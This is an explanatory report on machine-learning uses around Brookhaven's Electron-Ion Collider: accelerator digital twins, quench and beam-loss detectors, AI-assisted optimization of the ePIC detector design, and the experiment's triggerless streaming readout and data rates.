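The Booster work is an example of physics-informed machine learning. *Advancing Nuclear Physics with Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to bring physics into a model through its initial assumptions, its inputs, or the penalty for wrong answers during training. This helps most when data are scarce. A network trained only on Booster measurements would have had 337 of them, while the simulation supplied more than 800,000 examples for each direction. The fit also expresses its result as the strength of a particular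 magnet, which an engineer can inspect.

But fitting a physics model can reveal only the kinds of error the model includes. Kelly and colleagues let only the quadrupole strengths vary, so a stray field or a badly calibrated monitor could look like a weak quadrupole. Two results suggest that the model is missing something. At two monitors, the readings disagreed with the corrected model more often than its stated uncertainties allow. The fit also linked the errors of distant magnets in a pattern that did not appear when the team repeated the fit with simulated readings.

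Statistical models are unreliable outside their training data, and the Booster networks were trained only on simulations with quadrupoles at 94 to 106 percent of nominal strength. With wider ranges, more of the simulated beams became unstable and the networks became less accurate. If a quadrupole suddenly lost a tenth of its strength, operators would need the fast model but could not rely on it. They could still run Bmad, which is slower. Hoffstaetter's collaboration is developing a successor, SciBmad, that runs on graphics processors and calculates derivatives itself, which may remove some of the need for neural networks.

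Ordinary changes in operation can cause the same problem. *Robust Errant Beam Prognostics with Conditional Modeling for Particle Accelerators* (2023) warns that a model trained on one beam configuration at the Spallation Neutron Source, a proton accelerator in Tennessee, may not be valid for the next.

### Twins in operation at Brookhaven

Lin described two working digital twins in July 2026. One covers the Booster magnets that push the beam aside during slow extraction, when particles leave the ring gradually. Settings can pass in both directions between this model and the real magnets. The other twin, which runs as a digital shadow, covers the beam line that takes those particles to the NASA Space Radiation Laboratory.

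A live model at Brookhaven can therefore adjust real magnets, but Lin gives no figures for how well it controls the beam. This is hard to check. The position monitors do not work during normal slow extraction because the radio-frequency cavities are off, and the critical stretch has few other instruments. Staff have installed a camera there but do not yet have software to analyze its images. The link runs through an operator's screen, and Lin does not describe the model making changes unattended. One of EIC-BeamAI's current grants is for developing autonomous control of the ion accelerators.

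For the NASA line, the main difficulty is determining what beam enters it. A full simulation of slow extraction takes too long to run live, so the team infers the incoming beam from measurements made while varying a quadrupole. This is hard in the horizontal direction because the particles' energy spread also widens the beam. *Machine learning applications for improving accelerator operations at the hadron injector complex* reports experiments with real-time models of the AGS too. Neither Lin nor Hoffstaetter lists a digital twin of RHIC.

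RHIC can contribute only through its records, which are harder to use than their volume suggests. Lin says Brookhaven's data often lack context, such as how the magnets were arranged or how an instrument was calibrated. Magnet settings and beam profiles also arrive at different times. If a program pairs a beam reading with the wrong magnet current, it will learn the wrong relationship. Brookhaven, Jefferson Lab and three other institutions have funding to develop a common format for such data.

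Some useful signals were never archived. Operators at the AGS used to tune bunch merging by watching live signals on an oscilloscope, and the team had to digitize and log these signals for its reinforcement-learning work. Nobody can now record any signal that RHIC's operators watched but did not save.

The Booster model still calculates quadrupole strengths from a formula that physicists fitted to tune measurements from 1992 and 1993. The tune is a property of the whole ring, so those measurements could not have shown that D8 was weak.

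### Measured detection rates

The EIC will depend on superconducting magnets and cavities, which have almost no electrical resistance as long as they stay very cold. In a quench, part of a magnet or cavity warms up and becomes resistive, and the current then heats it further. A quench in a magnet can release a large amount of stored energy into a small piece of conductor and cause permanent damage, according to *Data-Driven Optimisation of Superconducting Magnets at CEA Paris-Saclay* (2026). *Using LSTM recurrent neural networks for monitoring the LHC superconducting magnets* (2016) describes the LHC's conventional protection, which measures the voltage across each magnet and acts when the resistive part of that voltage crosses a threshold.

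Researchers hope machine learning will give an earlier warning. *Advancing Superconducting Magnet Diagnostics for Future Colliders* (2022) reports that a prototype found anomalies in 77 percent of a set of acoustic data, but only when the data were analyzed later. An anomaly is useful for protection only if it reliably comes before a quench and leaves time to act.

Better figures are available for cavities and beams. *A Two-Stage Machine Learning-Aided Approach for Quench Identification at the European XFEL* (Boukela, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) concerns an X-ray laser near Hamburg with 800 superconducting cavities. *Review of Time Series Forecasting Methods and Their Applications to Particle Accelerators* (2022) covers attempts to predict faulty pulses at the Spallation Neutron Source. *Anomaly Detection in Bunch Oscillations for Early Warning of Sudden Beam Loss* (Haigh, Horak and colleagues,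 2026) uses recordings from SuperKEKB.

| Machine and method | Faults caught | False alarms | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| European XFEL, existing quench detector | 93% | 20% of other faults | Live |
| European XFEL, physics model with clustering | 93–95% | 4–7% of other faults | Offline |
| Spallation Neutron Source, neural network | 64% | Under 0.05% of normal pulses | Offline |
| SuperKEKB, neural network | 86–90% | 1 in 173 recordings | Offline |

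The false-alarm figures are not comparable because each has a different denominator. At the European XFEL, the test contained 354 cavity faults, of which 87 were quenches. The existing detector monitors each cavity for a sudden drop in its quality factor, which falls when the cavity loses more energy. It detected about 81 of the quenches but also raised 54 false alarms, so 40 percent of its alarms were wrong. Boukela and colleagues first compared each cavity's signals with the equations for a healthy one, then compared the shape of any mismatch with 76 earlier quenches. This combination of physics and a fairly simple statistical method reduced the false alarms to roughly 11 to 19, depending on how they measured similarity.

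The Spallation Neutron Source produces 60 pulses a second, so a program that checked every pulse with a false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent would stop a healthy beam about every 33 seconds. If each reset took one second, the machine would lose 3 percent of its running time. Another test, in *Uncertainty Aware Deep Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2023), caught more than 40 percent of the faulty pulses with a false-positive rate below 0.5 percent. At a rate of 0.5 percent, false stops would come about every three seconds.

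Faults are harder to catch when their type is missing from the training data. The network in the table caught only 45 percent of such faulty pulses. The model in the 2023 test had a higher average uncertainty for an unfamiliar type, which operators could use to judge when to distrust it.

At Jefferson Lab's CEBAF, machine learning has mostly helped explain faults that have already happened. When a cavity in one of the newer modules fails, the system saves 17 signals from each of the module's eight cavities so experts can work out which one failed first. *SensOFormer* (2026) presents a neural network that identifies the right cavity 84.8 percent of the time, about as often as earlier networks. It also identified the type of fault more accurately than an earlier network after training on only a quarter of the labeled examples. This can speed up repairs, but it doesn't prevent the fault.

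### Thirty microseconds of warning

SuperKEKB has a more urgent problem because its beam is sometimes lost within tens of microseconds, and the existing abort system needs 20 to 30 microseconds to dump it safely. These losses have damaged collimators, the blocks that catch stray particles, and part of the Belle II experiment's innermost detector, which physicists have since kept switched off. The leading explanation is dust falling into the beam.

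Before many of these losses, the bunches start to oscillate. Haigh and colleagues trained a network to predict each bunch's position from the previous 3,000 readings and set an alarm to go off when its predictions became poor. On average, the alarm came 25 to 30 microseconds before a signal standing in for the existing sensors. A safe dump needs about 28 microseconds of warning in the worst case, and the alarm gave at least that much in only 29 to 32 percent of the losses. In the 24 losses that also quenched the final focusing magnets, the alarm was always early, but by only 16.5 microseconds on average.

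The single false alarm offers little reassurance because the test covered so little beam time. Each of the 173 recordings spans only about 100 laps, or one millisecond, around a real loss, so together they cover less than a fifth of a second. A detector that raised a false alarm once a second would probably have raised none in the test. Haigh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure the true false-alarm rate from these data. They also have not yet shown that the network can run fast enough for live use.

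Changes to the machine also affected the results. Before the 2025 and 2026 runs, staff removed vacuum sealant suspected of producing the dust. The position readings became noisier. One of the simpler detectors had beaten the reference signal in 75 percent of the 2024 losses, but now did so in only 35 percent. Detectors that continually compared each signal with its own recent average did much better, beating the reference signal in 75 to 88 percent of losses after some recalibration.

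### Interlocks and operators

An accelerator's safety should not depend on a tuning program. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains how the LHC separates protection from tuning. A "beam permit" depends on the operating mode and the condition of the beam and equipment, and interlocks can withdraw it when those conditions are not met. Passive protection, such as collimators, does not depend on a decision. At SuperKEKB, sensors that detect lost particles trigger fast magnets, which steer the beam into a dump.

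Limits built into the program, like those of the SuperKEKB injection team, help only if the safe range is correct. A hardware interlock is useful because it responds to the beam or equipment regardless of what caused the problem.

Brookhaven National Laboratory says that operators can watch AI-driven changes in real time and that built-in safeguards keep the systems within safety limits. It does not say what those limits are or how an operator would override a program. The digital shadow on the NASA line gives people the clearest control, because the model cannot change a magnet by itself. Boukela and colleagues propose an intermediate level of human control, in which several detection methods run together and an expert makes the decision if their results conflict.

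### When an alarm is worth having

Hoffstaetter's claim that machine learning could make operation safer is reasonable, but Brookhaven has so far shown only part of it. The Booster fit identified unusual magnet behavior from a special set of measurements, with plenty of time for analysis. D8 was a persistent error in a working machine. Stopping a sudden failure would require a model that detects it from normal operating data and reacts quickly enough.

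Safety also depends on what the new alarm is allowed to do. If it can only add a reason to stop the beam, the old protection still works when the algorithm misses a fault, and the main drawback is lost running time. A mistake is more serious if the new alarm can cancel an existing one, as a program meant to reduce false quench alarms might. At the European XFEL, an undetected quench can interrupt operation for up to 24 hours.

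Cooling each new proton beam at the EIC takes half an hour, so one false dump a day would use at least 2 percent of the running time. SuperKEKB recorded 102 sudden beam losses in 155 operating days in 2025 and 2026, so an alarm that caused one false dump a day there would have dumped more healthy beams than failing ones. At the 2024 detection rate, it would have caught only about 30 of the 102 losses early enough to dump the beam safely. Such an alarm might still be worth using if it saved a detector.

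An automatic shutdown would be a poor response to minor faults. *Anomaly Detection of Particle Orbit in Accelerator using LSTM Deep Learning Technology* (2024) reports that CEBAF lost 7.3 hours of beam time to ten magnet incidents in one quarter, an average of 44 minutes each. Dumping the EIC's beam on a false alarm could lose nearly as much time as such a fault, so a message to the operators would make more sense. The CEBAF work aims to provide such messages.

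Haigh and colleagues recommend running their detectors in "shadow mode", logging every alarm without acting on it, to find out how often the detectors are wrong. Brookhaven could do this in its pre-accelerators before the EIC is ready. Now that RHIC has shut down, similar tests on an ion beam that circulates for hours must be done at another laboratory or wait until the EIC is commissioned.

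## Designing the detector with optimization algorithms

Since 2019, physicists have also used optimization algorithms to help design EIC detectors. In simulation, the algorithms have repeatedly found better designs, but it is hard to trace ePIC's present dimensions to them.

### ePIC from the beam pipe outward

The central part of ePIC is 9 meters long, according to *The 2027-2034 Vision for Nuclear Physics in Canada* (2026). It has a barrel around the collision point and a stack of disk-shaped detectors at each end, one in the direction the electrons travel and the other in the direction the protons travel.

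The beam pipe has an inner diameter of 62 millimeters. Silicon sensors in the tracker around it record points along the path of each charged particle. The magnet bends these paths only slightly. In a 1.5-tesla field, for example, a particle with a momentum of 5 GeV/c moving at right angles to the beam follows an arc with a radius of about 11 meters. Over 70 centimeters, its path bulges only 5.5 millimeters from a straight line.

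Physicists also need to know what kind of particle made the track. Kaons contain a strange quark and pions do not, so telling them apart helps to show which kind of quark the electron struck. For slow particles, ePIC measures flight time. At 2 GeV/c, a kaon falls about 90 picoseconds behind a pion over one meter, but at 10 GeV/c the gap is less than 4 picoseconds. Faster particles require Cherenkov detectors, which record the light that a charged particle emits when it moves through a material faster than light does. The light leaves at an angle θ to the particle's path:

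cos θ = 1/(nβ)

Here n is the material's refractive index and β is the particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light in a vacuum. At a given momentum, a heavier particle is slower and emits its light at a smaller angle.

ePIC has three Cherenkov detectors, one in the barrel and one at each end, according to *R&D Efforts in Cherenkov Imaging Technologies for Particle Identification in Future Experiments* (2026). The one at the proton end, the dual-radiator ring-imaging Cherenkov detector (dRICH), covers angles of about 3.5 to 25 degrees from the proton beam. Particles first cross a slab of aerogel, a very light transparent solid, and then more than a meter of gas. Mirrors focus the light from both materials into rings on the same sensors. The aerogel identifies slower particles and the gas faster ones, up to about 50 GeV/c.

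Calorimeters then stop most particles and measure their energy. *Calorimetry for the ePIC Experiment* (Klest, 2024) gives formulas for the calorimeters' accuracy, from which the errors in this table are calculated. The figure for the crystals is a requirement, while the others are expected performance.

| Region | Material for electrons and photons | Error at 10 GeV | Material for hadrons | Error at 10 GeV |
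|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron end | Lead-tungstate crystals | 1.2–3.1% | Steel and plastic scintillator | Mainly identifies muons |
| Barrel | Lead and scintillating fibers, with silicon pixels | 1.9% | Steel and scintillator from sPHENIX | 28% |
| Proton end | Tungsten powder and scintillating fibers | 3.3–4.4% | Steel and scintillator, 65 layers | 15% |

The 6 GeV electron that turned through 60 degrees in the first section's example would hit the barrel. The calorimeter there would measure its energy to about 2.3 percent, which would add an error of nearly 5 percent to x. ePIC must also mistake no more than about one pion in 10,000 for an electron. The barrel's silicon pixels help by recording the shape of the particle shower inside the lead.

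The magnet surrounds the inner barrel calorimeter, and the steel calorimeter from sPHENIX surrounds the magnet. Smaller detectors are more than five meters away along the beam lines. On the proton side, the B0 system detects photons and tracks charged particles that leave at small angles. Roman pots detect protons that stay close to the beam, off-momentum detectors detect charged fragments of nuclei, and a calorimeter measures neutral particles such as neutrons. Detectors on the electron side measure the luminosity and detect electrons that barely changed direction.

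### Testing a design in simulation

Physicists test a design by building it in software. *Simulation Study for Particle Identification with the dRICH of the ePIC Experiment* (Boasso, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the programs involved. One file defines the position, size and material of each part. Geant4, the standard simulation program, sends particles through this geometry and calculates where they scatter, lose energy or produce light. Another program, EICrecon, reconstructs the particles from the simulated signals as it would from a real detector's signals. Since physicists know which particles they put in, they can score the design by how well the reconstructed particles match them.

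For a Cherenkov detector, the usual score is the separation between pions and kaons:

Nσ = |θ_K − θ_π| · √N_γ / σ_θ

The numerator contains the average number of photons detected, N_γ, and the difference between the average angles for kaons and pions. The error on the angle of a single photon is σ_θ. More photons help because their errors partly cancel.

For example, in aerogel with a refractive index of 1.02, the formula for cos θ gives an angle of 11.35 degrees for pions and 11.19 for kaons at 14 GeV/c, a difference of 2.9 milliradians. With ten photons per particle and an error of 3 milliradians on each photon's angle, Nσ = 2.9 × √10 / 3, or about 3.0. If physicists set the cutoff halfway between the two angles, about 7 percent of the particles of each kind are misidentified.

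One physicist can work through this loop by hand, as Rey Cruz Torres did for EIC trackers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory between 2020 and 2023, comparing geometries and pixel sizes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet Rey Cruz Torres* (2026). But, as with the accelerator's settings, there are too many combinations to try them all. If a detector has eight adjustable dimensions with ten values each, there are 100 million designs. At ten minutes per design, 50 processors would need 38 years to test them all.

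### Trading one goal against another

A detector also has more than one score. Adding a silicon layer provides another point on each track but costs money and puts more material in the particles' way. Suppose physicists have simulated four trackers:

| Design | Momentum error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | $12 million |
| B | 1.3% | $8 million |
| C | 1.5% | $9 million |
| D | 2.0% | $5 million |

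Design B is both cheaper and more accurate than C, so there is no reason to build C. Each of the other three is the best choice for some budget. They form the Pareto front, the set of designs that no other design can beat on one goal without being worse on another. The front shows physicists that an extra 0.3 percentage points of accuracy costs $4 million, but they have to decide whether the gain is worth the money.

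To tell whether a search is making progress, physicists measure the hypervolume, the region of results that the front equals or beats. With two goals it is an area. They first choose a poor reference result, here an error of 2.5 percent and a cost of $14 million, and then add up the rectangles between it and the front:

(1.3 − 1.0) × (14 − 12) + (2.0 − 1.3) × (14 − 8) + (2.5 − 2.0) × (14 − 5) = 9.3

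A surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the designs already simulated, can help choose which design to simulate next. Gaussian processes, the statistical models used in accelerator tuning, work here too, usually with a separate model for each goal. Suppose they predict an error of 1.6 percent and a cost of $6 million for design E, 1.4 percent and $9 million for F, and 0.9 percent and $13 million for G. E would add 0.8 to the hypervolume, G would add only 0.1, and F would add nothing because B already beats it, so the program would simulate E next. In practice, it averages the gain over the surrogate's uncertainty, as in accelerator tuning.

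Genetic algorithms are an alternative. They keep a population of designs, combine and alter the best ones, and simulate the resulting designs. They usually need more simulations but can run many at once, and they work better when scores jump suddenly.

### The first study, on the dual-radiator detector

Cisbani, Del Dotto and colleagues were the first to apply Bayesian optimization to an EIC detector, in *AI-optimized detector design for the future Electron-Ion Collider* (2019; journal version 2020). They varied eight quantities in an early version of the dRICH: the refractive index and thickness of the aerogel, the radius of the mirror and its position in two directions, and the position of the light sensors in three.

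The optimization scored each design by the harmonic mean of its pion–kaon separation at 14 GeV/c, where the aerogel distinguishes the particles, and at 60 GeV/c, where the gas does. A harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a design needed good separation from both materials to score well. Each round simulated 20 designs in parallel, and the search met its stopping rule after about 55 rounds, or 1,100 designs. A random search was still far from the best score after 2,000 designs.

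| | Original design | Optimized design |
|---|---|---|
| Separation at 14 GeV/c | 3.0σ | 3.16σ |
| Separation at 60 GeV/c | 2.8σ | 3.30σ |
| Combined score | 2.9 | 3.23 |
| Highest momentum with 3σ in aerogel | 12.5 GeV/c | 13.5 GeV/c |
| Highest momentum with 3σ in gas | 58 GeV/c | 64 GeV/c |

The combined score rose by 11 percent, well above the random variation of about 2 percent between simulations. If particles were identified using a cutoff halfway between the two angles, wrong identifications at 60 GeV/c would fall from about 8 to 5 percent. But the EIC needs this detector only up to about 50 GeV/c, which the original design already exceeded. The smaller gain in the aerogel is more useful because it widened the momentum range where both the aerogel and the gas work from 0.5 to 1.5 GeV/c. The gas begins to identify kaons at about 12 GeV/c, so the aerogel has to work beyond that point.

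Several of the best values were at the limits the team had set. The aerogel reached its maximum thickness of 6 centimeters, up from 4 in the original design, and its maximum refractive index of 1.030. Part of the improvement therefore came from using more aerogel, and a better design may lie outside the limits. The score did not include cost. Cisbani and colleagues also left out interactions with neighboring detectors and background from other particles in real collisions, and they described the gain as valid within their model's assumptions.

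### The tracker of ePIC's forerunner

In *AI-assisted Optimization of the ECCE Tracking System at the Electron Ion Collider*, Fanelli, Papandreou and colleagues (2022) describe their 2021 work optimizing the tracker in the detector that the ECCE group proposed for the EIC. This study had more influence than the previous one because it was part of a design competition. Reviewers chose ECCE's design as the reference from which ePIC developed.

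In the first phase, the group compared combinations of sensor technologies to decide which to put in the barrel and the disks. In the second phase, a genetic algorithm adjusted 11 dimensions: the positions of nine silicon disks along the beam and the radii of two cylindrical gas detectors. The three goals were smaller errors in momentum, smaller errors in angle, and fewer lost tracks. For each design, Geant4 simulated 120,000 pions in the complete detector.

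The designers required the algorithm to keep the disks at least 10 centimeters apart and penalized disks that whole sensors could not cover neatly. They first kept the support structure fixed because other parts constrained it, then let the algorithm vary the angle of the support cone in a separate study. Changing the angle concentrated cables and supports in a smaller dead area. In simulated decays of D⁰ particles that passed through the affected region, the error in the D⁰ mass was more than 10 percent smaller than in the main design. This was a useful check because the optimizer had never used D⁰ decays in its scores.

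People made the final choices. After each round, the physics, computing and detector design teams discussed the Pareto front, rejected some layouts and set up new searches around others.

### AID2E

The current project, AID2E, started in 2023 with money from the Department of Energy. William & Mary's $1 million grant is part of a $1.45 million award shared with Brookhaven, Jefferson Lab, the Catholic University of America and Duke University. Over two years, the team wants to use its software in the EIC's regular simulation runs and apply it to more parts of the detector. It also plans to add large language model agents to help coordinate the work under researchers' supervision.

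In *AI-Assisted Detector Design for the EIC (AID(2)E)* (2024), Diefenthaler, Fanelli and colleagues argue that physicists usually optimize each part of a detector separately and then fit the parts together, which can miss better combinations. AID2E is meant to optimize several parts at once, but its published studies so far treat them one at a time.

*Scalable AI-assisted Workflow Management for Detector Design Optimization Using Distributed Computing* (Anderson, Bashyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the software's three layers. An optimizer proposes designs, a program called iDDS turns each one into computing jobs, and PanDA sends the jobs to available machines. PanDA originally handled data for ATLAS, an LHC experiment, where it serves more than 170 computing sites. Physicists can also run the optimizer on one machine or a local cluster. The distributed version makes sense when a simulation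 takes much longer than the wait for a free computer.

The team first tested the system on DTLZ2, a set of formulas with a known Pareto front. A search passed if it came within 5 percent of the true hypervolume. In 2024, searches with four goals and 50 or 100 adjustable parameters had not passed after 1,000 trials. Anderson and colleagues later ran a case with five goals and 100 parameters and reached similar hypervolumes on one computer and on the distributed network. Distributing the work therefore didn't harm the search, but both searches could still have fallen short of the best answer.

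In *Scalable AI-assisted Workflow Management for EIC Detector Design Across Distributed Heterogeneous Resource*, Guan, Bashyal and colleagues (2025) report that the test with 50 or 100 parameters took longer on the network than on a single computer. The test's formulas take almost no time to evaluate, so the program spent most of its time choosing the next trial. The network should help with Geant4 simulations, which are much slower. In the team's dRICH runs, five designs were in progress at once, though jobs sometimes had to wait because machines were busy.

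For the dRICH, Diefenthaler and colleagues varied seven parameters: the radius of the aerogel disk, and the radius and two position coordinates of both the mirror and the curved sensor surface. They kept the aerogel's thickness and refractive index fixed. The mirror had to stay close to the back wall, and the sensors had to stay inside their box. For each design, the program simulated 12,000 pions and kaons at two momenta and in three angular ranges. The search converged after 150 designs.

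Some of the designs the optimization found did better than the planned detector. The planned geometry was already close to the best for particles near the beam, so most of the room for improvement was at larger angles. Diefenthaler and colleagues called the results preliminary and presented them to ePIC's dRICH group.

Anderson and colleagues repeated the exercise through the distributed network in 2026, with kaon–proton separation and angular coverage as additional goals. They report that the hypervolume rose steadily as they ran more trials. This is weak evidence of a better detector, because adding a design can never lower the hypervolume of all those tried so far. They do not compare the results with the planned dRICH or with a random search. The run shows that the whole chain of simulation, reconstruction and scoring works on remote computers with a realistic detector.

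AID2E's other early target was the B0 system, where the magnetic field is uneven. The program varied the positions of the B0's four tracking disks to improve the momentum measurement and increase the share of particles that reach the calorimeter behind them. Diefenthaler and colleagues described the problem but gave no improved layout.

The software is also used outside the EIC. Fanelli (2026), in *AI-Assisted Detector Design and optimization Environment*, says that Jefferson Lab's experiments have adopted it for calibration and alignment. For example, it was used to align a Cherenkov detector in the CLAS12 experiment. Such work may test the software better than design does, because physicists can check its answers against real data from a working detector.

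### What the algorithm cannot choose

Tanja Horn, a physicist at the Catholic University of America who works on AID2E, says that AI can find the best solutions "only within the objectives and constraints defined by physicists", according to Brookhaven National Laboratory. The 2019 study, for example, scored the gas at 60 GeV/c, so the optimizer improved a momentum range that the EIC hardly needs. AID2E later scored it at 40 GeV/c, which is closer to the physics requirement.

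Physicists also have to limit the number of goals. Diefenthaler and colleagues say their preferred Bayesian method handles up to four effectively. The time the method needs to choose the next trial grows roughly as the number of earlier trials raised to the power of the number of goals. With four goals, doubling the number of trials could make each choice take 16 times as long. Genetic algorithms can handle more goals but need more simulations.

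Optimizing the hardware with today's reconstruction software can also favor a layout that will perform worse with later software. Suppose layout 1 gives an error of 2.0 percent with the present software and layout 2 gives 2.2 percent. Physicists would build layout 1. If better software later reduced the errors to 1.9 and 1.5 percent, layout 2 would have been the better choice. *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues, 2026) recommends optimizing hardware and software together when they depend on each other in this way. This matters for ePIC because physicists will probably replace its reconstruction programs several times before the first collisions.

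The problem may be manageable, because many design changes don't require changes to the reconstruction, as Berg, Bizzozero and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Acceleration of Muon Collider R&D*, drawing on the EIC's experience. They also recommend choosing the measures of success before training a model and judging a detector by the physics it can deliver, since a good score on an intermediate task may not lead to a better measurement.

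### Which dimensions came from an algorithm

The best-documented influence of optimization algorithms on ePIC is indirect, through ECCE's tracker. The layout has since changed. ECCE's tracker also used hits from a time-of-flight layer at the electron end, while Natochii and colleagues place ePIC's time-of-flight detectors in the barrel and at the proton end. The positions that were best for ECCE are therefore not necessarily best for ePIC.

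| Part of ePIC | Basis of the present design | Known role of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker | ECCE's layout, later revised | Helped to choose ECCE's technologies and positions |
| dRICH | Prototypes, simulations and construction limits | Found better designs; no adopted change reported |
| B0 system | Conventional design | Studied; no adopted change reported |
| Barrel calorimeter for electrons and photons | Earlier calorimeters and sensors for a space telescope | AID2E lists it as a use; no result reported |
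| Crystals at the electron end | A similar detector at Jefferson Lab | None known |
| Barrel calorimeter for hadrons | Reused from sPHENIX | None known |

Practical engineering concerns can outweigh an optimizer's results, as they did for the aerogel. Boasso and colleagues give its current thickness as 4 centimeters, the same as before the 2019 study. Their simulations confirm that a 6-centimeter aerogel would work better, but the collaboration has no plans to use one because it would be harder to build.

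The refractive index did move in the direction the algorithm had suggested, from 1.019 in the earlier plan for ePIC to 1.026 now. The new value is within the range of 1.025 to 1.030 that Cisbani and colleagues found nearly as good as their optimum. Boasso and colleagues, however, explain the change by comparing two aerogel samples, and they credit the new one's greater optical clarity as well as its higher index. They do not mention the optimizer, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

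Boasso and colleagues also simulated the effect of sensor noise. ePIC will use silicon light sensors, which work in a magnetic field but become noisier as radiation damages them. After five years at the highest luminosity, each sixth of the dRICH could record about 50 false hits in the three nanoseconds around a collision. In the simulation, this noise lowered the aerogel's momentum limit by about 1.5 GeV/c, more than the 1 GeV/c gained in the 2019 optimization. They conclude that the aerogel's momentum range would still overlap enough with the gas's.

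### Choices that are still open

Large changes to the detector are becoming harder to make. Kim (2026) reports in *The Barrel Imaging Calorimeter of the ePIC detector at the Electron-Ion Collider* that the barrel calorimeter for electrons and photons passed its preliminary design review in 2025 and is moving toward its final one. Still, Guan and colleagues said in October 2025 that many design questions remained open. Diefenthaler and colleagues expect AID2E to be useful during construction as well, when a shortage of material or money forces a change. The loss of British funding for two outer layers of the silicon tracker is one such shortage. An optimizer could compare simpler trackers and show how much accuracy each would lose, provided that engineers supply realistic costs.

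A second detector, if funded, would offer far more design freedom. *ML for the hKLM at the 2nd Detector* (2026) concerns a possible outer section that would identify muons and measure neutral hadrons. Its starting design has 14 layers, each with 5.55 centimeters of steel and 2 centimeters of scintillator. The steel makes particles interact, and the scintillator turns some of their energy into light. Within a fixed total depth, more steel leaves less room for scintillator. The study uses Bayesian optimization to explore both thicknesses and the number of layers, and a neural network to identify the particles and measure their energy. Like the hKLM, the detector proposed in *Design and Performance Studies of a Granular Thin HCAL-MuID Detector* (2025) is not part of ePIC and assumes AI-based reconstruction from the start.

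## Recording 500,000 collisions per second without a trigger

The false hits that limit the dRICH's aerogel also create the hardest problem for ePIC's data system. Once radiation has damaged the light sensors, the dRICH alone could send several times as much data as the rest of the detector, almost all of it noise. Physicists are developing neural networks to remove that noise while the detector runs. Conventional electronics and software do most of the other processing between the sensors and the archive.

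### What a trigger does

In most collider experiments, a trigger selects which collisions to record. The detector holds its signals in a small memory for a few millionths of a second while fast circuits check a rough summary, such as the total energy in a calorimeter. If the summary passes a threshold, the electronics read out the whole detector; otherwise, new signals overwrite the old ones.

The trigger has to decide which collisions to keep based on poor information. Suppose it requires at least 5 GeV in the calorimeter. Because its readings are coarse, it might accept 90 percent of collisions with 6 GeV and only half of those with 5 GeV. Physicists then have to correct their counts for the collisions it rejected, and any mistake in the correction carries over into the result. In *Computing Model Overview*, Diefenthaler (2026) lists removing this bias among ePIC's reasons for recording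 without a trigger.

ePIC will use streaming readout, which means that every signal above a sensor's own threshold moves down the chain with a time stamp. Software looks for collisions later, using information from the whole detector. Battaglieri, Deconinck and colleagues (2024), in *The ePIC Streaming Computing Model*, add that the system will have almost no dead time and can use commercial computers in place of custom trigger circuits. Physicists will also be able to study noise and background directly. The drawback is that noise now reaches stages from which a trigger would have kept it.

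ePIC can afford this because its collisions are fairly rare and small. At the peak luminosity of 10³⁴, a process with a cross-section of one microbarn (10⁻³⁰ square centimeters) happens 10,000 times a second. Diefenthaler (2024) puts the total for electron-proton collisions at about 50 microbarns, which gives the 500,000 collisions a second that Brookhaven quotes. The cross-section is about a hundredth of those at RHIC and the LHC, and a typical collision produces only about ten particles. Battaglieri and colleagues consider every one of these collisions worth keeping.

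Five hundred thousand collisions per second is the maximum rate. At a run's average luminosity of 3 × 10³³, the rate would be about 150,000 per second, and in the early years, at 10³³, it would be 50,000. Even at the maximum, only about one bunch crossing in 180 produces a collision, but the readout electronics must keep up with a 98.5-megahertz clock. The clock is slightly faster than the real crossing rate because 100 of the ring's 1,260 bunch positions stay empty (Hsu, 2025).

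### From the sensor to the archive

When a photon hits one of the dRICH's light sensors, a silicon square three millimeters wide, the sensor produces a pulse of current. If the pulse is above a threshold, a chip connected to 64 sensors sends on the sensor's number and the arrival time, in steps of 40 picoseconds. Dropping everything below the threshold is called zero suppression. Battaglieri and colleagues estimate that the whole detector digitizes on the order of 100 terabits a second at its front end, and that about 10 terabits of this continue to the later electronics.

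Four of these chips feed a readout board, which merges their data and sends them down an optical fiber at up to 10 gigabits a second (Geminiani, Achari and colleagues, 2026, *Radiation tolerance tests on key components of the ePIC-dRICH readout card*). The fibers lead to data-aggregation boards away from the detector, each of which can take up to 48 fibers. Each aggregation board contains a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new configuration. An FPGA can run a small neural network on data as they pass through.

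About 200 online computers then combine the signals from all parts of ePIC. They group the data into time frames of 65,536 clock ticks, or 0.665 milliseconds, and pack about 1,000 frames into each file. A disk buffer can hold roughly 72 hours of files in case the network fails. Brookhaven and Jefferson Lab will each archive a complete copy of the data, and other computing centers around the world will help with reconstruction and simulation.

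| Stage | What it removes | Use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Signals below threshold | None so far |
| Readout board | Little or nothing | None so far |
| Aggregation board | dRICH noise; most detail from the luminosity detectors | Neural networks in development |
| Online computers | Remaining excess noise and background | Possible |
| Host laboratories | Nothing before archiving in the first years | Background filter, tested on simulations |

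Without a trigger, only the time stamps show which signals belong together. The most demanding detectors need a clock that varies by no more than about 5 picoseconds. *Summary of Electronics, Readout and DAQ and Streaming Computing WG Joint Workfest* (Barbosa, Landgraf and colleagues, 2026) reports a variation of less than 2 picoseconds in laboratory tests.

The custom chips are less settled because the manufacturer TSMC is closing the production line that several of them were designed for. It will accept no new designs for that line after September 2026, so two of the chips have to move to a different manufacturing process.

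### Which number belongs where

Diefenthaler (2026), in *ePIC Streaming Computing Model and E0-E1 Data Flow*, gives a maximum of about 2 terabits a second from the readout boards, of which 1.6 terabits are noise. The system would record about 115 gigabits a second:

| Source of recorded data | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| Collisions | 62 |
| Sensor noise | 41 |
| Synchrotron radiation | 6 |
| Electron beam hitting leftover gas | 4.5 |
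| Ion beam hitting leftover gas | 1 |

The "up to 100 gigabits per second" in Brookhaven's article is therefore the rate after filtering, rounded down. The detector produces about 20 times as much data before filtering.

At 500,000 collisions per second, 62 gigabits per second is 15.5 kilobytes per collision. Noise and background add another 13 kilobytes, for a total of about 29. Before filtering, the detector produces 500 kilobytes per collision.

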